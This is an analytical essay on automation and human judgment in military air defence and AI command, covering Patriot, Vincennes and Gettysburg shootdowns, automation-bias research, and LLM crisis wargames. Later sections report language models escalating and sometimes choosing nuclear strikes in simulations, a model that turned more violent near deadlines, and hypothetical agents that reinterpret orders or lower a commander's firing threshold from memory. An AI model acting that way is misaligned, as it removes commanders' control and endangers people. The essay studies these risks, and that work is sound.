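| The encrypted identification signal | The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not show |
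| A second, unencrypted signal | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Crew training | It taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and spent too little time on false alarms |
| Safe routes for aircraft | Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account |

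The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, but here the word means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters; people made the decision to launch.

According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to do it, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. If the inquiry is right, the crew's main problem was that they lacked information and had no reason to doubt the computer. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The fault lay largely in other people's earlier decisions, including the broad classification rule.

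#### The Navy F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become available fired an interceptor. Its seeker had no ballistic missile to find, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

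Central Command's summary of its investigation gives a somewhat different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all took the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts are compatible if this was the order to bring the launchers to ready, but the summary does not establish that. It also does not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

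The second look added a person to the process without giving that person better information. It also split the permission to fire between two settings, so that an order that was harmless in one mode launched a missile in the other. A safer design would have shown the director, before the order went out, that the next available launcher would fire.

#### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that getting permission was often impractical against ballistic missiles, so the decision more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place.

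The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the encrypted identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification system after it had performed poorly in many exercises. In December 2004, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* described software that classified aircraft better and satellite radios that connected battalions with higher headquarters. The RAF's reviewing commander called for aircraft to check their identification signals with a controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

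Retraining people was harder. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley reports that the Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the computer's labels, but did not make the training much longer.

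### When people made the decision

Two US Navy cruisers have also shot down aircraft by mistake. In both cases the captain decided to fire.

#### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard.

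The ship's Aegis system provided accurate data, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A sailor had labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter after detecting a military identification signal, but the airliner was not sending one. The operator had left the equipment's search window over the airfield instead of moving it with the airliner, so the signal may have come from another aircraft. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending when it was actually climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* adds that the crew believed it was flying at the speed of a fighter.

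The captain had less than five minutes to decide, during a gun battle and while the ship was turning sharply. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that correcting either error would not necessarily have changed the decision. The aircraft was coming straight towards the ship from an airfield that the military used, and it had not answered repeated warnings. He concluded that the captain had acted reasonably.

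If Crowe was right, the captain was following something close to a fixed rule to fire at unidentified aircraft that keep coming and do not answer. An airliner whose pilots were not listening to the right frequency would meet those conditions too. The Navy could have examined that weakness in peacetime, without a five-minute limit.

A machine would not necessarily have done better. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. An automatic rule that used Aegis's altitude data would not have mistaken the airliner's climb for a dive, but it would have held fire only if its author had made climbing a reason to do so. Crowe recommended better displays, including one that showed whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These would have left the decision with the captain but made the correct data harder to misread.

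#### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The Houthis had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the fighters for cruise missiles.

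TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which describes repeated failures of the Gettysburg's identification system and of Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know the identification system was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier.

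Investigators called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they think a decision is wrong.

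Stopping the attack also took too long. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a halt. The ship had fired both missiles within about two minutes, so an order that slow could not have saved the second jet, whose pilot escaped without help from anyone with the authority to stop the firing.

#### Adding or replacing judgment

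The four shootdowns do not support a general rule that people should have more control, or less.

| Case | Who or what launched | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The battery crew, trusting the computer's label | A narrower rule, or headquarters' picture of the airspace |
| F/A-18, 2003 | By Hawley's account, the automatic mode, after an order to get ready | A clear warning that "ready" meant "fire" |
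| Flight 655, 1988 | The captain, relying on the crew's reports | A display that showed the aircraft was climbing, or a rule that took account of it |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | The captain, with faulty equipment | An up-to-date count of the aircraft still in the air |

Replacing the captain's judgment with a rule might have helped the Vincennes, because the data were good, but not the Gettysburg if the rule had relied on the same faulty identification system. Adding a better-informed person might have saved the Tornado, but the extra step before the F/A-18 shootdown did not prevent it.

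### Automation bias

The Patriot crews' trust in their computers is an example of *automation bias*, which Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* describes as a tendency to accept computer-generated output without question. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the computer has not flagged it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed both effects in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flying task. Students who monitored the instruments without help noticed 97% of the events that mattered. Students with a computer aid that was usually right noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid did not flag them. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice, even though other instruments contradicted it.

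How a system presents a decision can make the bias worse. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators were significantly less accurate when the computer offered a single solution for approval and that solution was wrong. Sharkey considers this arrangement unacceptable for weapons, and also rejects giving a person only a short time to veto an attack. The argument is sound where there is time for something better, but it would rule out most automatic defence against missiles. Sharkey also blames the 2003 Patriot shootdowns on the demand for a fast veto. That does not fit the British inquiry's account of the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew had to launch the missile themselves.

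#### The nine-country experiment

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults, in representative samples from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They gave a first answer and could then change it, in some cases after seeing a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn varied how they described the adviser, including how thoroughly it had been tested, and measured how often participants changed their answers. They also asked about participants' knowledge and experience of AI.

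They found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected their answers.

This result suggests that short training courses carry a risk, because a crew that learns just enough about a system to be impressed by it may supervise it worse than a crew that distrusts it. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and did not train anyone, so it cannot show what a particular course would do. The participants were also members of the public and were not under fire.

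In a more recent experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues also tested civilians. Participants were briefly shown images, in which they had to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate than they had been on their own.

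#### Evidence from soldiers

Some research with military participants has measured opinions instead of performance. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, used survey experiments at American war colleges to ask officers how far they would trust or support hypothetical AI weapons with different kinds of human oversight. The answers are useful to anyone planning to introduce such weapons, but an officer who is sceptical in a questionnaire may still accept a computer's label with 10 seconds left to decide.

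The Army's trials are closer to the real task. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software with a unit of soldiers, and added a fire coordination centre to give them a wider view of the airspace. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still too frequent. The soldiers had not reached the intended standard in training, so it was impossible to separate the effects of the new centre from those of poor preparation. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

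Boredom contributes to the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of Patriot crews, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley recommends training crews on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system, but doubts that anyone can supervise a complex automatic weapon reliably for long. An exercise could at least measure how well a crew supervises the system. If instructors insert 50 false threats among the real ones and the crew rejects only five, a commander should not count on the crew to catch the machine's mistakes.

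### When to withdraw permission

A commander can decide in advance what would make a permission invalid. In Erskine's collection of policy advice, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams recommend that, for software that informs decisions about going to war, experts identify in advance when someone must reassess the risks. Weapons need similar triggers. Someone has to watch for each one, and the machine needs an instruction to follow until the risks are reassessed.

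| Trigger | Who should notice | What the machine should do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian traffic appears | The operator, with help from air traffic controllers or a lookout | Alert the crew and hold fire, except at objects that match a known missile's speed and path and are about to hit |
| Identification equipment fails | The equipment, through a regular self-check, and the technician on watch | Stop treating silence as a sign of an enemy, and ask an operator to approve shots at anything that could be an aircraft |
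| The enemy changes tactics | Intelligence staff, and crews who see something new | Keep firing at threats that testers have covered, and refer new types to a person |
| Alarms exceed the expected rate | Software that counts them, and the watch officer | Warn the officer, save the data and require approval where time allows |
| Someone updates the software | The engineer who installs it, before the weapon returns to service | Run with the weapon disconnected until testers have repeated the relevant trials |

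Turning the whole system off is rarely the best response. USS Stark had its gun on standby when two missiles hit it, and Patriot was of little use against ballistic missiles once its crews needed outside permission for every shot. Withdrawing permission only for doubtful targets can keep the defence against clear ones in place.

#### Silence from the identification system

A failed identification system is especially dangerous if nobody knows it has failed. Suppose there are 20 friendly aircraft for every enemy one, and enemies never send the right reply. If the system gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft, a silent track is about 83% likely to be hostile, which is above the earlier firing threshold of 75%. If a fault cuts the reply rate to 50%, a silent track is only about 9% likely to be hostile, but it would look the same on the display.

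A ship's crew can check for this fault by regularly interrogating a friendly aircraft whose position they know. If the aircraft does not reply, either its equipment or the ship's is faulty, and the crew should try another aircraft. Had the Gettysburg's crew done this shortly before firing, they might have discovered that they could infer very little from a missing reply that night. The fault was intermittent, though, so one successful check would not have been enough. The Navy later found similar identification problems on other ships, and officials say it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

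#### Too many alarms

The alarm trigger needs to be a specific number, or tired officers will argue about what counts as unusual. Suppose tests lead a navy to expect an average of two alarms a day, arriving independently. Seven or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 220 days. If a fault or a change in traffic triples the average to six, the crew would see seven or more on about 39% of days, so this trigger would usually reveal the problem within a few days. A lower trigger would reveal it sooner but cause more needless interruptions.

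An attack also produces many alarms, so the same rule should require a warning to the watch officer rather than an automatic shutdown, which could disarm the machine just as the attack begins. The officer then has to find out whether the alarms are real, for example by comparing them with another ship's radar. Too few alarms can also mean that a sensor has failed or that the enemy has learned to avoid detection.

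#### After a false engagement

A commander who has just learned of a false engagement will probably not know what caused it. In his first public account of the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe said the airliner had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

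Recent cases have been just as unclear at first. In March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American fighters to Kuwaiti air defences. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot them down, which would point to a pilot's mistake rather than a ground battery. CENTCOM has also blamed friendly fire for the loss of an American F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran*.

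The commander should therefore suspend automatic fire at that kind of target before investigating, unless the suspension would expose people to a more likely danger. Other units with the same software or identification equipment should hear about the problem at once, since they may have the same fault.

Anyone on watch should be able to order a pause, because a junior sailor may be the first to hear a pilot on the radio. If a stop order takes five minutes to go through the chain of command, a ship that can fire once a minute could attack several more aircraft before the order arrives. Crews should practise the pause and time it. Only a commander who knows why the pause happened and what has changed since should be able to restore automatic fire, even if that takes longer.

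## Why open-ended tasks are hard to authorise in advance

Suppose an officer wants to order a machine to "stop the enemy from using this valley". The machine has armed drones, cameras along the road and permission to act for two weeks. A lieutenant would understand the order at once. But to authorise the machine's decisions in advance, the officer has to write down what it should do in each situation.

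An officer might start with a narrow rule, such as "attack military vehicles on the valley road". With good recognition software, it might work until the enemy starts moving supplies in farm trucks, or on foot at night along a path the cameras do not cover. The officer can add conditions, but the number of situations to consider grows quickly. If ten yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether a truck carries soldiers and whether children are nearby, they combine into 1,024 situations. Twenty such facts make more than a million. The officer can shorten the list by grouping similar situations, but the enemy is looking for facts that nobody thought of, and grouping does not help with those.

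New options also appear during the task. The machine might find that it could crater the road, jam the drivers' radios, attack a fuel depot 40 kilometres outside the valley or breach a dam upstream. Breaching the dam would close the road effectively, but it would also drown a village. The officer did not forbid it because they had not thought of it. A list of permitted actions would rule out breaching the dam, but the order would then specify a fixed set of actions instead of a goal, and an enemy who learned the list could work around it.

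Success is no easier to define. Suppose that destroying the only bridge would stop 95% of enemy traffic but cut 4,000 villagers off from their hospital, while attacking vehicles one by one would stop 60% and leave the bridge standing. Whether stopping the extra 35% of traffic justifies the harm to the villagers depends on what the enemy is carrying that week and how badly it needs the cargo. A simpler measure, such as "no enemy vehicles on camera", avoids that judgement, but a broken camera would produce the same result.

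The political purpose may also change. In the second week, the two governments might agree that the enemy army will go home, and its route out runs through the valley. Leaders who had wanted the road closed would then want it open, and an attack on the retreating column could restart the war.

The officer could still authorise parts of the task, such as attacking tanks on one stretch of road tonight. But most of the task is deciding how to combine those parts as the enemy adapts, which is hard to do in advance.

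### Missile-defence software in 1985

Computer scientists argued over a much larger version of this problem in the 1980s. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", to develop one. Computers would have to detect the attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to the warheads and check the results.

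In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he had resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme, on computing. He had worked for years on software for military aircraft and did not object to defence research, but he thought nobody could build missile defence software that anyone would have reason to trust.

He first argues that programmers who write software to aim weapons have to make assumptions about the targets to choose recognition methods and filter out noise. Here they would not know what the warheads or decoys were like, and the enemy could change both on the day of the attack.

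No one could test the system realistically either, since that would take a mass nuclear attack. Parnas explained why software needs such tests more than older kinds of engineering do. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and work out the rest, because a slightly heavier load causes slightly more strain. But a tiny change in a program's input can lead to completely different behaviour, so engineers can learn little from two successful tests about the cases between them.

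Finally, there would be no time for repairs, because the war Parnas was considering would last 30 to 90 minutes. He pointed out that military software becomes reliable because people fix it in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and computer trucks used in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

Parnas also doubted that mathematical proof could replace testing. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft filed under the initials JMC, probably the computer scientist John McCarthy, replied that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Later work supports this reply. In 2009 an Australian team proved that about 8,700 lines of an operating system matched their specification, and AI now makes long proofs much easier to write. But better provers do not remove Parnas's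 second objection. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody had a specification of the attack that they could trust. For the valley, someone would first have to specify what counts as "using" it.

#### What later missile defences show

Parnas did not expect another 20 years of research to change his conclusion. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, considers that estimate far too conservative because ballistic missile defence still has problems. The paper includes no test results or interception figures.

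Missile defences have performed better since then. Patriot did well against ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel and only a few got through, although some failed on their own. These cases show that software can defend against ballistic missiles.

Parnas, however, was writing about a system that had to work the first time it was used, against an attack unlike any before it. Patriot had already fought one war, and its engineers had 12 years to revise it before the next. Later defences have also faced conventional warheads, so their owners can survive some failures. If an enemy launches 1,000 nuclear warheads, a defence that stops 90% of them lets 100 through. The later successes therefore fit Parnas's account of how software becomes reliable, but his main claim remains untested because nobody has launched such an attack.

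### What automation needs and war disrupts

Lindsay, who co-wrote the table sorting tasks by data and judgment, extends the argument from software to institutions, the laws, standards and routines that let people work together. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and billing because maps follow a standard format, trips are similar and passengers agree on what they want. In war, an enemy tries to spoil the data, and even people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

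Lindsay takes eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning, and finds most of them hard to meet in war. Applying the same conditions to two particular tasks shows how much tasks can differ in meeting them.

| Favourable condition | Ship's gun against missiles | Closing the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs and outputs | A radar track goes in, and "fire" or "hold" comes out | Reports of every kind go in, and almost any action could come out |
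| Many past examples | Test flights and recorded traffic, but few real attacks | Few, because every valley and enemy is different |
| Clear goals and feedback | The missile breaks up or hits the ship | Results take weeks, and people disagree about them |
| No need for wide background knowledge | Speed and path are usually enough | Local politics and the enemy's plans both matter |
| No need for detailed explanations | A record of the track explains most shots | Commanders and courts will ask for reasons |
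| Tolerance for error | High for wasted shots, low for friendly aircraft | High for a missed truck, low for a flooded village |
| A pattern that changes slowly | A missile has to fly fast towards the ship | The enemy can change methods overnight |
| No special physical skill | The gun stays on its mount | Someone may have to search houses or hold a bridge |

Lindsay thinks tolerance for error is the easiest of these conditions for armed forces to meet, because commanders expect some mistakes. The condition that change be slow is harder to meet if AI speeds up war, as its supporters expect, because the patterns it has learned will then go out of date sooner. Lindsay expects enemies to make this worse by moving the fight to places and targets the machines were not trained for, or by harming civilians in new ways. Leaders would then have to reconsider what they wanted, as well as get better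 data.

Ukraine is a partial counterexample. CSIS describes how Delta, the country's battlefield software, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. Ukraine's force uses about 400 types of drone, and Delta now combines drone data with data from satellites, microphones and civilians who send reports to a chatbot. So war can create the shared standards that automation depends on, especially if the fighting continues for years along a slow-moving front. Lindsay's theory allows for this, since armies have their own routines and some wars are more regular than others. But Lindsay's joke that war at machine speed will always be ten years away is now less convincing than the rest of the argument. Delta can show an officer who is in the valley, but it can't determine what Ukraine would accept in exchange for closing it.

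### Agents that plan their own steps

An *AI agent* can fill in some of the gaps in an order by itself. It combines a language model with a memory and tools such as databases or sensors. It plans a step towards a goal, takes it, checks the result and plans again.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes a commander who suspects that a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks an agent to work out which. Although nobody has programmed the agent to search for hostages, it might notice that three cameras picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. This is a large practical advance, because older systems could pursue only goals that someone had coded or trained into them beforehand. A machine could now make a serious attempt at the valley task.

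Davidovic argues that the same abilities shift initiative and interpretation from people to the machine. This shift is clearest when the machine is compared with a weapon that looks for one type of target.

| | Weapon given a target type | Agent given a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The order | "Attack this type of radar in this area for an hour" | "Stop the enemy from using this valley" |
| What counts as a target | The authorisers have listed it | The agent infers it from the goal |
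| The steps | Search, match and attack | The agent sets its own sub-goals and reorders them |
| When it asks a person | At a threshold someone has fixed | When its reading of the instructions leads it to ask |
| Effect of experience | None until someone changes the software | Its memory can change the next choice |

In one of Davidovic's examples, shade from trees altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle. An agent that has this case in its memory might accept lower confidence the next time it sees a similar vehicle under trees. That could be a sensible inference, but a commander who set the confidence threshold for firing at 0.75 has not agreed to a lower one.

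Someone who launches an anti-radar weapon has decided that radars of a certain type in a certain area are worth destroying, but an officer who gives an AI agent an open-ended task in a valley has not decided whether the fuel depot, the dam or the farm trucks there are worth destroying.

Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's command software, relies on an agent of this kind. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Its Defense Innovation Unit has since offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of unmanned vehicles in plain language. An officer may soon be able to type the valley order and have software act on it.

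One reply to Davidovic is that people exercise judgment when they build and test the agent. Davidovic answers that an agent may reinterpret an order so many times that neither the developer's intention nor the commander's explains the result. Another reply is that people could monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the agent would process too much information for anyone to follow without a second AI, which would also have to do some interpreting.

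Both answers rest on a modest standard, that human judgment should be part of the ordinary explanation of why a strike happened. This is a good standard, but Davidovic goes too far in concluding that agents which combine battlefield data for lethal operations cannot meet it. As Davidovic also recommends, designers can put some limits in ordinary code, so that the language model does not interpret them. Such code could block every strike outside the valley or on an unlisted type of target. A person's decision would then explain why the agent did not strike the dam, but not why it chose one truck over another.

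#### When software narrows the choice

Decision-support software can settle much of a choice even if a person approves every strike. Suppose 400 reports about the valley arrive overnight. The software keeps 30 of them, works out 12 possible actions and shows the officer the three it ranks highest, all of them air strikes. The officer can reject all three, but doesn't see the discarded report from a teacher who says that tomorrow's trucks will be carrying families, or the seventh-ranked option, which is to crater the road while it is empty.

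Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect owned the right kind of gun and was near the scene, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. If the prosecutor charges the suspect, the officer's omission mostly explains why.

Human staff also discard most of what they receive, and no commander could read everything, but a commander can ask a staff officer what was discarded and why. A force that uses software for this needs a substitute, such as having analysts read a random sample of the discarded reports. The sample has to be large, because if analysts read 50 of the 370 and find nothing important, there could still be about 20 important reports among the rest. These checks are becoming more urgent as the software spreads. CSIS reports that the Pentagon made its Maven targeting platform a formal programme in March 2026.

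### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models handle open-ended military problems by having them play through crises. An influential early experiment was Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, led imaginary nations that could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and a separate model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models.

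#### Crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both players chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

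No model gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. This is a problem for anyone planning to control an agent with a time limit. A ship's gun behaves the same way throughout the period it is permitted to fire, but an agent that still has to close the valley by midnight may act differently as midnight approaches.

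The rules of the game account for some of the violence. Every game produced a winner, so a player that gave way risked losing. Payne also included random accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's action with a more escalatory one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and both times an accident caused the last step.

#### A benchmark of 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked simpler questions far more often. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The team varied the wording of the scenarios and the country the model was advising to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on each of eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

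| Measure in the escalation scenarios | Result |
|---|---|
| Threat or use of nuclear weapons | From 8% of answers (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) |
| Use of nuclear weapons | Under 2% of answers for every model |
| Same answer in all five runs | 43% of prompts, from 25% (DeepSeek) to 72% (Gemini) |
| Nuclear option in some runs but not others | 24% of prompts |
| Threat or use, by country advised | 31% of answers for North Korea, 10% for the United States |
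| Effect of added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a nuclear strike | From a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 8, depending on the model |

Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of cases, so a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. The differences between countries may be partly justified, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. The models' explanations sometimes cited national nuclear policies, including China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

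The team ran the models at a setting that allows random variation. A developer could change that setting to make the answers more repeatable and the system easier to test. But if a model sometimes threatens a nuclear strike and sometimes holds back, making it give the same answer every time does not mean that a person has chosen that answer.

Jensen and colleagues also repeated a sample of the questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and 39% of the others, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. So even in a short written scenario, the experts' list did not cover everything a model would propose.

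#### What the simulations leave open

Other evidence is less alarming. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices resembled human ones in the early rounds but diverged later. Their explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about how to defeat an opponent. However, in an earlier wargame between the United States and China, which Payne cites, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. For an order that runs for two weeks, the divergence in later rounds may matter more than the average level of aggression, because a short test would miss it.

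GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the benchmark. It almost never chose to use nuclear weapons when answering single questions, but Payne found that the taboo against them did not restrain the models when they were playing to win over many turns. Testing GPT-5.2 in only one of these set-ups would have been a poor way to predict its behaviour in the other.

These results don't predict how often a real system would recommend an attack. The models had no staff to question and no real intelligence to check, and nobody would die if they were wrong. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a similar experiment, studies the models' reasoning and explicitly avoids claiming that they behave as human leaders or states do. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and warn that their findings hold only for the versions they tested, all older than the best models now available.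 Still, the results varied enough that an officer who approved one of these models after a single good run would often have been wrong about the next run.

### Letting a machine start a war

Deeks (2024), in *Delegating war initiation to machines*, considers the most consequential open-ended decision, whether to start a war. States may come to believe that only automated force can protect them from hypersonic missiles and other very fast attacks, but using it could amount to letting a machine make that decision. Deeks asks whether a country's leader may legally hand the decision over and, if so, whether the leader should.

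Whether a leader can authorise a machine's actions in advance depends on what those actions are. If the machine only shoots down an incoming missile, the leader can still decide how to respond, but if it also attacks the place the missile came from, it has made much of that decision. Interception is a narrower task than retaliation, although an interceptor that hit an airliner by mistake could also start a war.

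Two machines can also start a fight that neither country intended. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by Deeks in which an encounter between autonomous underwater vehicles escalates into war, partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot. Each side's rules might look reasonable. One navy's vehicles might jam any sonar that comes too close and return fire when shot at, while the other's fire a warning shot when jammed. Two officers could review either set of rules, agree on the right response to every situation listed, and still miss the danger, because neither list would include the other navy's rules.

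Erskine and Miller are equally concerned about software that advises leaders on whether to fight. When states judge whether a rival will attack, they assume that its leaders deliberate, feel fear and may hold back. That assumption becomes less reliable if software shapes the decision. Advice may also conflict, since each of the 18 US intelligence organisations could have its own AI and its own recommendation.

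Governments have paid this problem little attention. The Geneva talks concern weapons used during a war. A non-binding statement that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024 goes a little further by mentioning the risks of escalation and of making wars easier to start. Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in decisions about going to war "imminent and inevitable", but acknowledge that they are speculating. Speculation fits their evidence better, because they point to intelligence analysis and to contracts between AI companies and the military, and do not show that any government has consulted a model on such a decision.

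Governments have been reluctant to write such rules even for themselves. Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all, but it commits each ally only to "such action as it deems necessary". The members still have to decide what to do when an attack comes.

### Orders to subordinates

Commanders have long given people open-ended orders. Under *mission command*, NATO's general approach to command, a leader explains the purpose and the desired result and leaves the method to subordinates. The idea dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army. If an officer can order a lieutenant to close the valley, it may seem inconsistent to object to the officer giving a machine the same order.

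Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, accept much of the comparison. They argue that as robots become more capable, people should command them by setting intent and limits rather than controlling each action. But besides a clear order, mission command requires the commander and the subordinate to have a shared understanding of the problem, and trust based on competence at the task. The subordinate also has a duty to use disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues find that for several of these principles, whether a machine can meet them depends on the machine and its role.

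An officer who gives an order to a lieutenant, however, leaves the judgment open and appoints another person to make it, so the order is not a pre-authorised decision. If the lieutenant sees families among the trucks and holds fire, a person has decided to spare them. The lieutenant can also recognise that news of peace talks changes what the officer would want, can refuse an unlawful order, and may have to explain the decision in court.

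An agent might hold fire in the same case, which matters most to the families, but the officer would still need some reason to expect it to make the same choice next time. Armies trust lieutenants because they have trained them, watched them in exercises and given them harder tasks as they improved, not merely because they are human. An agent could build a record in the same way, and a good one would justify giving it more freedom.

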